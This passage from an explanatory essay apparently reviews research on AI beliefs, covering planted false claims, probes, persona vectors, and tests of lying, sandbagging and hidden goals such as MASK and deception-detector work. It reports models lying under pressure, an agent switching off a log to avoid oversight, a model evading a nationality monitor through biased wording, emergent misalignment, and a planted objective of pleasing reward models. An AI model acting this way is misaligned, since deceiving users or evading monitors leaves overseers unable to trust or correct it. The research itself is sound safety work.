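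Slocum and colleagues used a standard truth probe to compare planted claims with ordinary knowledge. They counted a planted claim as successful if the probe classified it as true and the real fact as false. Planting claims through documents and through prompts both worked well by this measure on most subjects. But the prompted models had often given up their claims under pressure, so a standard probe can classify a claim as true even when the model would soon give it up.

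A stricter test looked for any linear difference between planted falsehoods and knowledge. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

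Even if a probe can distinguish a planted claim from ordinary knowledge, this doesn't show that the model disbelieves the claim. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine what their probe had picked up, and found features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on this difference. A person might likewise remember a strange news story differently from a dull one and still believe both.

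*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* objects that planting a belief doesn't remove the basic problem, because researchers must still check whether the belief took hold, using the same methods they would use for any other belief. The objection is correct, since the researcher knows what she planted but not whether the model believes it or is only acting as if it does. But planting does give her a clear prediction about what should change and an untrained copy to compare the model with.

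It helps to know how a model would score if it were only playing a role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used prompts, training and other methods to give Llama 3.3 70B the roles of historical figures such as Darwin, who would have believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light. They also studied models that they had made "emergently misaligned", meaning that narrow training had caused broadly harmful behaviour. They scaled the probe scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1.

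| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The misaligned model's figures concern different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the first row shows shallow role-play. That model claimed the character's identity 98% of the time, but it seldom defended the character's false beliefs and its internal scores hardly changed. Most of the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues planted with documents don't fit this pattern. The middle row is harder to classify, because the model defended its claims about as often as the misaligned one did, but its probe score changed less than half as much.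 An interpretationist would be inclined to count these as beliefs, while a representationalist would want to know what caused the answers. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid training a new model for every claim. They trained one model on documents about many false claims, stating each document's claim in a special part of the prompt, and then put a new claim there. They counted a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. For example, a model told that New York City is Canada's capital and lies in the Himalayas should estimate that the capital is thousands of metres above sea level. On simple questions, the success rate rose from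 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000.

Part of this rise comes from the model no longer mentioning where it got the claim. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on 30% of new claims but did so without naming the source only 8% of the time. Training on 100 documents for each of 40 claims raised these figures to 56% and 28%, so it changed both what the model did and how it described its actions. When a user pushed back, the new beliefs were also weaker than those planted one at a time.

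Because the behaviour was open to this doubt, Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they would tend to make the model produce. They counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". These words were prominent when the original model dealt with a false claim from its prompt, but not when the trained model did. As a side effect of planting, models trained on documents about a single claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones. They might simply have become more gullible, but the lens results suggested that they still recognised other false claims as false.

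### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede object more generally that existing probes can't distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, accepting a claim means treating it as settled for the purposes of some action, whether or not one believes it. An engineer designing a footbridge may assume that a crowd will fill it from end to end, though she thinks this will probably never happen. She draws conclusions from the assumption, keeps it consistent with her other assumptions and acts on it. A model's acceptances could therefore meet the conditions of coherence and use, and also that of accuracy if the model mostly accepted true claims.

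According to Friedman and Duede, philosophers distinguish beliefs, which respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, from acceptances, which depend on what is at stake. The engineer would drop her assumption about the crowd if she were deciding how many ice creams to sell on the bridge. Training a probe to match sentences with the labels "true" and "false" doesn't train it to detect this difference. Friedman and Duede add that some beliefs may be fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different ones. One of the models that Slocum and colleagues trained may have fragmented beliefs. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

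The experiments with planted claims provide part of an answer. A model told to say what it "actually" believes has reason to drop any claim it has only accepted, but models trained on documents mostly didn't drop the planted claims. The tests in which a user pushes back are less helpful. In the second round of Sutradhar and Roger's version, the user claims to have checked authoritative references that contradict the model. That is evidence, so a model that believed the claim and responds to evidence might well back down, while one that was following instructions might stand firm. Sutradhar and Roger don't say that the model believes claims about its own situation, because its behaviour alone can't show whether it does or is going along with what it was told.

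A better test would change the stakes and keep the evidence fixed. Suppose researchers have trained a model on documents about baking cakes at 450°F, and the model must set the oven temperature for a bakery. It can order a test bake for $1. A spoiled batch costs $5 in one version of the prompt and $1,000 in the other. The prompts are otherwise identical, so neither gives an extra hint about the right temperature. If the model has a credence of 0.9 that 450°F is right, skipping the test has an expected cost of 0.1 × $5 = $0.50 in the first version and 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 in the second. A model that believed the claim and cared about the costs would therefore order a test only in the second version.

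That change in behaviour would not show that the model had merely accepted the claim, since anyone would check more carefully when a mistake is expensive. The researchers need to measure something that the cost of a spoiled batch shouldn't affect. They could ask the model to predict how the cakes will turn out at each temperature, or offer it a small bet on the result with the same payoff in both versions. They should also test what happens when the cost stays fixed and the evidence changes.

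| Change | What a belief predicts | What acceptance predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A spoiled batch becomes much more expensive | More checking, but the same predictions and bets | The model may go back to predicting that 350°F is right |
| Three test cakes burn at 450°F | Confidence in 450°F falls | The model may keep using 450°F while the task seems to require it |

Some philosophers think that high stakes can affect whether a person believes something outright, even if her evidence stays the same. The test should therefore measure credence, or degree of confidence, which is less likely to depend on the stakes.

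A representationalist can accept this test by saying that responding to evidence but not to stakes is part of the causal role that makes a state a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition already requires the model to use the state in a way that suits a belief. Friedman and Duede have shown that this condition needs spelling out and that ordinary probes don't test it, but they haven't ruled out other internal methods that could. Researchers could record the model's state for "cakes bake at 450°F" in both versions of the prompt, and check whether it stays the same when the stakes rise and changes when the cakes burn. They could also alter the state and check whether the model's predictions change accordingly.

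She can add that behaviour is limited evidence too, because a model that wanted to seem consistent could make the same predictions in both versions, whatever it believed. Friedman and Duede would answer that nobody can tell which internal state to record until they have watched the model in many different situations. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that of trying to understand flight by studying a single ostrich feather. They accept work on models' internals but think it should start from careful observation of behaviour.

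The two approaches would be hardest to reconcile if the internal state stayed the same in both versions but the predictions went back to 350°F in the expensive one. A representationalist might say the model still believed the 450°F figure but caution had overridden the belief. Friedman and Duede could say the researchers had found something other than a belief. To decide between these explanations, the researchers could alter the state in the expensive version and check whether the small bets or the predictions changed. If neither did, the state would fail the use condition in that version, and the researchers would have no good reason to call it the model's belief about the bakery.

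## Whether attitudes belong to the model, the conversation or the character

The bakery test compares answers to two versions of a prompt to find out what one model believes. But each version creates a separate instance, and two instances of the same weights can disagree. Suppose Anna gives a chatbot a report in which an engineer judges a footbridge sound, while Ben gives the same chatbot a report in which another engineer describes serious cracks in it. Neither of them asks it to play a part or argue a side. Anna's instance argues for keeping the bridge open and puts its chance of failing its next inspection at 2%, while Ben's argues for closing it and puts the chance at 70%. If each instance also bets and advises accordingly, the two instances seem to hold opposite beliefs sincerely.

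An investigator who treats the chatbot as a single believer could combine the two conversations and report that it lied to Anna, telling her the bridge was safe while believing it was dangerous. If each conversation has its own beliefs, that report is wrong, because the belief that the bridge was dangerous belongs only to the other conversation.

### Ways of counting believers

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the main candidates for what has the attitudes: the weights, an instance, a conversation "thread" that can pass from one model to another, or a character. A character might exist only within one instance, or be the same character wherever the same weights produce it.

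When a conversation changes partway through, whether its parts have the same holder of attitudes can depend on whether attitudes belong to the model, the conversation or the character. Suppose Anna's chatbot gradually changes until it calls itself Aura and says it is conscious. (Chalmers uses this name for a kind of character that many people have written to him about.) Ben's chatbot keeps its usual manner, but halfway through, the company transfers his conversation to a second model. In each row of the table, parts of the two conversations with the same number have the same holder.

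| Holder of the attitudes | Anna, usual assistant | Anna, Aura | Ben, first model | Ben, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Instance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Thread | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Character within one instance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Character shared by all instances of the same weights | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

### Weights, instances and threads

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers gives three reasons against attributing beliefs and desires to the weights. A model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere. Unlike an instance, it doesn't change during a conversation. Its behaviour also varies too much between contexts for any single set of beliefs and desires to fit it. The last reason is the most serious for an interpretationist, but it applies much better to beliefs about the bridge than to general knowledge. Anna's and Ben's instances would both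 say that steel rusts, because the same training taught them both. It is reasonable to credit the model with a standing belief that shows up in nearly every instance.

The hardware is a worse candidate. A company may process one message in a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, and a single chip may work on many people's conversations at once.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggested that each conversation might be a separate agent, and Simon Goldstein now defends this view with Harvey Lederman. In a comment on the pauldfr blog, Goldstein suggests that much talk of role play comes from a misguided search for one set of attitudes for a whole model. He thinks the attitudes of these agents are real in the way tectonic plates are, because they belong to the best theory of the data, which in psychology is behaviour. On this view, Anna and Ben talked to two agents that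 had read different reports, and the agents' disagreement is no stranger than one between two people.

Chalmers also ties the holder of attitudes to the conversation. As Congdon explains, one stage of a conversation succeeds another if the earlier stage's history becomes the later stage's context, and a thread is a series of stages linked in this way. The link works roughly like memory. The stages can run on different machines and even use different weights, since switching models doesn't seem to give the user a new conversation partner. A thread can be real even though many machines produce it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which also runs on computers around the world.

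Beckmann and Butlin think a new model means a new conversational partner. As a network processes each token, its attention heads store lists of numbers that later positions can look up, so each prediction depends on earlier activations as well as earlier words. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier activations (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin offer this as an answer to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argued that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next.

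Some of these links carry something like a plan, such as the features for a coming rhyme that Williams analyses. In one case, a feature for "rabbit" was already active when Claude began the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If the company had switched models after "His hunger", the second model would have received those words but not the stored numbers, which only the first model can use. It would have processed the text from the beginning and might have ended the line with "habit". The instance would therefore not have survived the switch. An instance does survive a move to another machine that runs the same weights, because the new machine recalculates almost exactly the same numbers.

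This argument is good if attitudes are internal states, but weaker if they are patterns in behaviour, because the second model may behave much as the first would have. An investigator needs to know about the switch in either case. Suppose Ben's first model works out in its private reasoning that the bridge failed a load test, but tells Ben that it passed, and leaves only that statement in the transcript. The second model reads the statement and repeats it. If the thread holds the attitudes, one entity lied and then forgot that it had. If the instance holds them, one entity misled another, and the second told Ben what it believed.

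Congdon would divide the conversation further. He expects that a reply would still be coherent if two models took turns writing one token each, though he hasn't tried it. He suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of single tokens. But a belief that lasted for one token would explain almost nothing, and interpretationists attribute beliefs because of what those beliefs explain.

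### Characters and role play

Aura raises a different problem, because the apparent beliefs change while Anna's model and conversation stay the same. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend treating chatbots as performers, because this lets people keep using words such as "belief" and "goal" without mistaking the system for a person.

A model playing a character is like an actor improvising, because its part is not fixed in advance. Many characters could have produced the text so far, and each new token narrows the range. If Anna had regenerated the reply, a different character might have answered. Before Aura first claimed to be conscious, there may have been no fact about which of several characters Anna was talking to, and so no fact about what that character believed.

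An actor has his own beliefs as well as his character's, but Beckmann and Butlin point out that the role-play account can be read as denying that the model playing Aura has any beliefs of its own. On that reading, there is only a simulator, which is very unlike an individual agent, and characters that are too fleeting to count as minds. An interpretationist could reply that a character need not last long to have beliefs. If the best way to predict the rest of Anna's conversation is to assume that Aura believes it is conscious, the interpretationist has the usual reason for attributing that belief, at least to Aura.

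### Persona vectors

Experiments suggest that some characters have a lasting basis in the model. Researchers have found persona vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to personality traits. They find each vector by comparing the activations when the model is prompted to show a trait, such as flattery, with those when it is prompted to suppress the trait. Steering the model along that direction strengthens or weakens the trait.

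Persona vectors help explain why narrow training can change a model's whole character. In one experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and it then named Hitler as someone it would invite to dinner. Training on a single command can't plausibly have taught the model whom to invite, so it must already have been capable of such answers. The training made them likely by shifting the model's activations in an "evil" direction.

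To study how characters relate to one another, Lu and colleagues prompted three models to play 275 roles, such as analyst and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The direction that accounted for the most variation ran from roles similar to the usual assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. During a conversation that gradually led a model to claim it was conscious, its activations moved steadily away from the assistant end. When the researchers limited this movement, the Aura-like behaviour disappeared.

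Other internal signals seem to depend on which character is active. Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. When the model plays its usual assistant character, the signal is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but when it plays an evil character, the signal is strong for phishing. A researcher who didn't know which character was active could easily mistake that character's preference for the model's.

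Beckmann and Butlin think these results make characters serious candidates for holding attitudes, particularly if models tend to settle into a few distinct characters and resist leaving them. Finding only four directions doesn't show that models settle this way, since characters could be spread evenly along all of them. Training provides better evidence. Models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on advice about extreme sports shifted in nearly the same direction, as if both were moving toward the same character. Models that turn evil during a conversation are also hard to steer back. Not every part a model plays is a character in this sense. The usual assistant still refuses harmful requests while playing Voldemort, but a model drawn more deeply into the part stops refusing them.

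Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on what makes a character persist. They gave Qwen3-32B an Aura conversation and altered the activations it had stored for the chatbot's earlier words, without changing the words themselves. They then asked it ten times who it was. The unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a "language model". The character therefore depended partly on earlier activations, which a transcript doesn't preserve. The experiment used one conversation and one model, and Beckmann and Butlin call the result preliminary.

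If Aura is a new believer, then oddly it begins its existence with access to the assistant's earlier beliefs and plans. Phineas Gage's personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain, but he kept his memories, and most people think he was still the same person. A character shared between conversations raises the opposite problem, because Anna's assistant and Ben's have the same temperament but no memories in common, and they disagree about the bridge. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times, since in both cases different experiences explain the different beliefs. Even if they are right, an investigator can't conclude that the character lied to Anna just because what it told her conflicts with what it learned from Ben.

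They leave open the choice between instances and the two kinds of character, as *This Is So Claude!* (2026) also notes. That paper expresses doubt that the ordinary notion of an AI includes activation vectors or regions of them. This matters when asking whom users think they are talking to, but an auditor can reasonably attribute attitudes to something users have never heard of if doing so predicts behaviour better. The choice would also matter less if developers could train a model so thoroughly that only the usual assistant remained, because the shared character and the model would then be almost the same thing.

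### Make-believe

Like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless because the chatbot lacks the right intentions. On his account, users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character, and they need not be deluded to do so. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it. Mallory thinks she was imagining an intelligent partner without believing that ELIZA was one.

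Users can still learn facts from the chatbot, as people do from other make-believe. Someone who says the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot, but her listener learns where the town is.

On this account, "the model lied" would be true only within the game. That seems inadequate when an agent has deleted a company's files, because a fictional intention can't delete anything. A fictionalist could answer that the story still carries information about the real program. Real objects partly determine what is true in a story, as the location of the real Baker Street makes it true that Sherlock Holmes lived near Regent's Park. But as Beckmann and Butlin point out, people who regard attitudes as a useful fiction still have to decide whether the story is about the weights, the conversation or something else.

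Mallory limits his conclusion to the chatbots that existed when he wrote, and allows that later systems might have intentions. He also treats the meaning of a chatbot's words as a separate question from whether its network contains representations, so the words could be meaningless even if the network had something like beliefs.

### How belief changes as a model reasons

Smolin and Wilder measured how much instances of the same weights differ in their beliefs. They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each of three domains. For each case, they asked the model to reason about the unknown, such as whether a patient had kidney disease, without asking it for a number. They sampled five separate lines of reasoning, then continued from each one five times, asking for a probability. This produced 750 answers per model in each domain.

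All 25 answers about a patient came from the same weights and the same medical record, but the line of reasoning each answer followed typically explained about half the variation among them. If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same line would have been no more alike than answers that followed different ones.

Suppose the five lines of reasoning lead to average answers of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The variance of these averages is 50 squared percentage points. If the answers that follow each line also have a variance of 50 around their own average, the line of reasoning explains 50/(50 + 50), or half, of the total variance.

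Chance determined which line of reasoning the model wrote, so the differences must come from the reasoning. Two instances that begin with the same text can therefore form different beliefs about the same patient, though they usually still have much in common. In a larger experiment with 20 lines of reasoning per case, Smolin and Wilder used the answers that followed one line to predict the answers that followed another, and the predictions were typically much more accurate than chance.

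The fraction of variation explained doesn't show how large the changes in belief were. If all 25 answers lay between 19% and 21%, the reasoning could still explain half the variation, and we could sensibly say that the model's credence was about 20%. Smolin and Wilder conclude that distinguishing an instance's beliefs from the model's will sometimes be useful, but they don't claim to have settled which of the two really holds them.

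Their experiment also can't show whether a belief belongs to an instance, a thread or a character, because each branch used only one model and the researchers didn't try to change the model's character. Researchers could extend it by giving Gemma's reasoning to DeepSeek and asking DeepSeek for the probability. If DeepSeek's answers followed the reasoning as closely as Gemma's did, the belief would seem to have carried over with the text, which would support the thread view. If DeepSeek gave its own usual estimate instead, the change of model would seem to have interrupted the belief.

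### From one instance to the model

An auditor often starts with a single striking transcript, such as one in which an agent writes that it wants to avoid oversight and then switches off a log. This is evidence about that instance. To support a claim about the model, she has to find the same apparent desire when she reruns the task, rewords the prompt and changes the task. She should also start some runs without the earlier conversation, in case it drew the model into an unusual character.

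The way she collects samples matters too. If she takes five answers from each of five lines of reasoning, and differences between those lines account for half the variance, the variance of her average is 0.5/5 + 0.5/25, or 0.12 times that of a single answer. About eight separate runs would be as precise, and 25 would reduce the figure to 0.04. Separate runs of a single prompt have a similar limitation, because any quirk of the prompt affects them all.

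A behaviour that rarely recurs can still be dangerous. If an agent switches off the log in one run in a thousand, and the company runs it a million times, it will switch off the log about a thousand times. That rate is a fact about the model under those conditions, even if only the instances that switch off the log want to avoid oversight.

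## Testing for lies, deception and hidden goals

An agent that switches off logging may be doing so to avoid oversight or only to save disk space. Calling a model's behaviour an "error", a "lie" or "deception" favours some explanations over others, and some of these terms require more assumptions.

### What each word assumes

Attributing an error to a model requires the fewest assumptions about its mental states. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats inaccuracy as believing something false, so an error requires a belief but no particular desire or intention. The paper follows a standard definition of lying, on which the speaker believes her statement is false and intends the hearer to accept it as true. A lie can therefore be true by accident, as when a builder says his bridge is safe but wrongly believes it is unsafe.

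*Strategic* deception, the kind that most concerns safety researchers, is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. A builder can deceive people without lying by saying that no inspector has ever closed his bridge, when no inspector has ever visited it. For this to be strategic deception, he must want some outcome and have a belief about what his listener will conclude.

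Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model that sandbags must believe it is taking a test, be able to do better, and intend to get a lower score, presumably because it wants something that a low score would bring. The models that built poor towers because they measured each block only once weren't sandbagging unless they meant to do badly. A model whose developers trained it to answer badly whenever a password is missing from the prompt probably isn't sandbagging either, since its bad answers may be only a reflex.

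### Four explanations of one false assurance

Suppose researchers show a model an inspection report that describes cracks in a bridge, and ask how likely the bridge is to be safe. The model answers 15%. In a second conversation, they give it the same report, but tell it to act as the agent of the company that built the bridge and reassure the council that is about to buy it. The model tells the council that the bridge is safe.

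This looks like a lie, in which the model thinks the bridge is probably unsafe and wants the council to think otherwise. But the two conversations are separate instances, and something in the second prompt, such as the company's confidence in its own work, may have changed the model's belief. The model may also be treating the scene as fiction and playing a part, without intending to mislead anyone. Or it may be following the instruction to reassure, without any belief about the bridge affecting what it says.

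A different observation would help to separate each pair of explanations.

| Explanations | Further observation | The first predicts | The second predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie or changed belief | The agent must decide whether to send the company's own crew across | It keeps the crew off | It sends the crew across |
| Lie or acted part | The model gets good evidence that real drivers will rely on its answer | It still says the bridge is safe | It drops the part and warns them |
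| Lie or obedience | The model learns that the council has already seen the cracks | It changes its story, for instance by claiming that repairs are complete | It repeats that the bridge is safe |
| Changed belief or acted part | The researchers end the role play and ask again | It still says the bridge is safe | It says about 15% |
| Changed belief or obedience | The researchers withdraw the instruction to reassure the council | It still says the bridge is safe | It no longer says so |
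| Acted part or obedience | The researchers keep the role but remove the instruction | It still says the bridge is safe, as a builder's agent might | It no longer says so |

Asking the model again is enough to tell a changed belief from an acted part, because in neither case does the model have anything to hide. It would not tell a lie from a changed belief, because a liar can keep lying. The first test therefore looks at a decision about the crew, although this assumes that the model cares what happens to them. A careful liar might also send the crew across to keep its story consistent. No single test is decisive, but if a model behaved like a liar in all three relevant tests, the other explanations would be much less plausible.

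### How MASK compares beliefs with statements

MASK is a benchmark of 1,500 cases designed to measure lying separately from error. Each case concerns a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The model answers a pressure prompt, which a person has written to give it a reason to say something false. For example, the model might have to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.

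To find out what the model believes, Ren and colleagues ask it a neutral question about the same fact three times. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they also ask two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they conflict, the researchers record that the model has no belief, so it can't count as lying about that fact. Another language model reads every reply and identifies which answer, if any, the reply commits the model to. A program then compares the results. The model has lied if its statement under pressure differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. Ren and colleagues checked 150 cases by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict in 86.4%.

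The procedure measures belief but doesn't test for intention. Instead, Ren and colleagues chose scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly mislead somebody. They left out prompts that claim to give new evidence, which might change the model's belief, and obviously fictional prompts, which might lead it to play a role. If the bridge case were in MASK, it would count as a lie under all four explanations, so the accuracy of the result depends on how well the scenarios are chosen.

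In some cases MASK doesn't measure the model's belief either, because the prompt supplies the relevant fact and the benchmark assumes that the model believes it. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent repeat of the study, reports that this applies to 274 of the 1,000 public cases.

### What the scores show

Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models available in early 2025. The table gives the results for three large models and a very small one, Llama 3.2 1B.

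| Model | Lied | Honest | Evaded the question or had no clear belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% |

Llama lied least often of the four, but it also gave honest answers least often. Usually it either avoided a clear answer or had no consistent belief to contradict. This complicates the study's best-known finding, that models trained with more computing power have more accurate beliefs but lie more. The link between computing power and lying weakened when the researchers left out cases where a model had no belief. It disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted whether the model ever lied. A post introducing the study, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, claims only that honesty does not improve with scale.

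Some later models have done much better. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard scores models by the percentage of 500 private cases in which they do not lie. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scores 95% when it reasons before answering, and Claude Opus 4 scores 88%. An experimental March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 56%, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scores 53%. Reasoning seems to help at least Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 82% with it and 72% without.

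*Smarter models lie less* takes the rising scores as a sign that capable models are more honest, and warns that MASK is becoming too easy. In the independent repeat, most of the seven newer models lied about as often as the original trend would predict, or more often, while two were much more honest. So capability doesn't seem to determine honesty in either direction. Ren and colleagues had already suggested that developers' design choices and later training explain the better scores, which fits the split among the newer models.

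*Smarter models lie less* also objects that the leaderboard rewards evasion. According to Scale Labs, models evade or lack a clear belief in about 25% to 35% of cases. If the figure is 30% for both Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, Sonnet lied in 5 of every 70 cases where it took a position (7%), and R1 in 47 (67%). Evasion makes both scores look better than they should, but it can't explain the difference between them.

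Ren and colleagues also checked whether the answers MASK classed as lies really were lies. After GPT-4o answered, they asked it whether what it had said was true, in a way designed to remove the pressure to lie, for instance by taking the model out of its role. Its replies matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had classed as honest or lying. But a model that always confessed would already match about 67% of the verdicts, because lies make up about two-thirds of those cases (44.5 out of 66.3). A confession also doesn't show whether the model was lying or playing a part, since an actor offstage will also admit that his lines were false.

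### Why deception detectors are hard to evaluate

A deception detector is a method for telling when a model is trying to deceive someone, often by applying a probe to its activations. To test a detector, researchers need transcripts they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that suitable examples don't yet exist. To label a transcript, researchers must already know what the model believed and intended, which is what the detector is meant to help them find out.

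Wrong labels could make researchers choose the wrong detector. Suppose they label 100 transcripts as deceptive, but in 40 of them the model was only playing a role. A perfect deception detector would flag the other 60 and score 60%. A detector that responded to any false sentence, including those spoken in a role, would flag all 100 and seem perfect.

One difficulty is that behaviour can mislead people without any plan to mislead them. A stick insect fools predators with its body. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it carries on in the same way, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes. (Telling the builder's agent that the council has seen the cracks is a test of the same kind.)

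It is hard to tell whether a trained model is planning to deceive or has just learned a habit. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitoring program penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have been planning to get round the monitor, or just have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. If researchers told the model that the monitor was off and it then began to mention nationality openly, that would suggest a plan.

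Smith and colleagues also doubt that MASK excludes role-playing. In one of its cases, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a thriller. When the researchers asked Gemini models whether such prompts were likely in real use, the models rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher as the likely author. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have biased these answers towards suspicion, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the stage directions without being asked to.

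These doubts apply to high scores as well as low ones. A model that detects a test might give a false answer because the story calls for one, and be counted as a liar. It might also answer honestly because it is being tested, in which case its score would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. If Gemini still believed it was Gemini, it would know that its claims to be Qwen were false. The researchers then told it that it could stop role playing and asked it to describe itself. After a MASK prompt, Gemini almost always identified as Gemini again, but after the plain statement that it was Qwen, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen. Changing that answer took strong contrary evidence or something close to a jailbreak.

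Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case Gemini was mistaken but honest. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it gave up the pretence as soon as they allowed it to, which suggests that it wasn't merely obeying the original prompt. This is fairly good evidence of a changed belief, but it comes from answers to questions, and Gemini had few chances to do anything that depended on who had made it.

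Obedience can be mistaken for deception too. In an early version of another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said the right answer would help him build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like an attempt to trick him, but then explained that it was deliberately trying to frustrate his plan. A model that meant to trick him probably wouldn't have told him so, and Gemma seems to have been trying to refuse while still answering with a letter.

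Labels can also mark a dishonest answer as honest. In one MASK case, a visitor asked a church's AI assistant whether the staff knew of any rodents in the building. The assistant admitted that they did, so MASK counted the answer as honest. But the assistant also made up reassuring details, such as that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK missed these because it checks only one proposition in each case. This matters less when researchers use MASK as its designers intended, to compare how often different models lie, than when they use its labels to train or grade a detector.

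### Ways round the labelling problem

Researchers could ignore whether the model intends to deceive and look only for statements it believes to be false. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector for them would catch every outright lie. But it would still need the same evidence about what the model believes, and it is unclear how it should treat fiction. An actor's lines aren't sincere, but it seems wrong to say that a novelist keeps stating things she knows to be false.

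Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes the reasoning contains a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept such plans as clear evidence of deception in current models. The absence of a written plan is weaker evidence of honesty, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer. If researchers label every transcript without a written plan as honest, a detector trained on those labels may only recognise written plans. It would then fail on a model that had learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, which is the case researchers most need it for.

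Agents that run code or operate other software offer better evidence of belief, because their actions can conflict with their statements. If the builder's agent tells the council that the bridge is safe and then books a longer route for the builder's own lorries, the booking is hard to explain as part of the sales talk. But real tasks are complicated and tend to allow other explanations. For example, the lorries might be too tall for the bridge.

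Smith and colleagues also propose a way to test a deception detector without labelling individual statements. Two equally good players compete at a game in which lying helps players win, and only one of them has the detector. Without it, each should win half the games. If the player with the detector wins 65%, the detector is providing useful information. The researchers would still have to find out what that information is. In Werewolf, for example, the detector might only identify when a player has the werewolf's role, which would make it useless outside the game.

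### Auditing a model with a planted goal

Researchers can also create a model whose goal they know and ask other people to find that goal. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, compares the problem to catching a corporate spy who does his job well while working for someone else. Each piece of his work may look fine, so an auditor has to find out why he does it.

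The researchers define an objective dispositionally, so a model has one if it behaves consistently with pursuing it in a wide variety of settings, including ones it did not meet in training. The objective they planted was to do whatever the model believed reward models would score highly, even when it knew that users wouldn't want it. Reward models are programs that learn to imitate people's ratings and then score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning.

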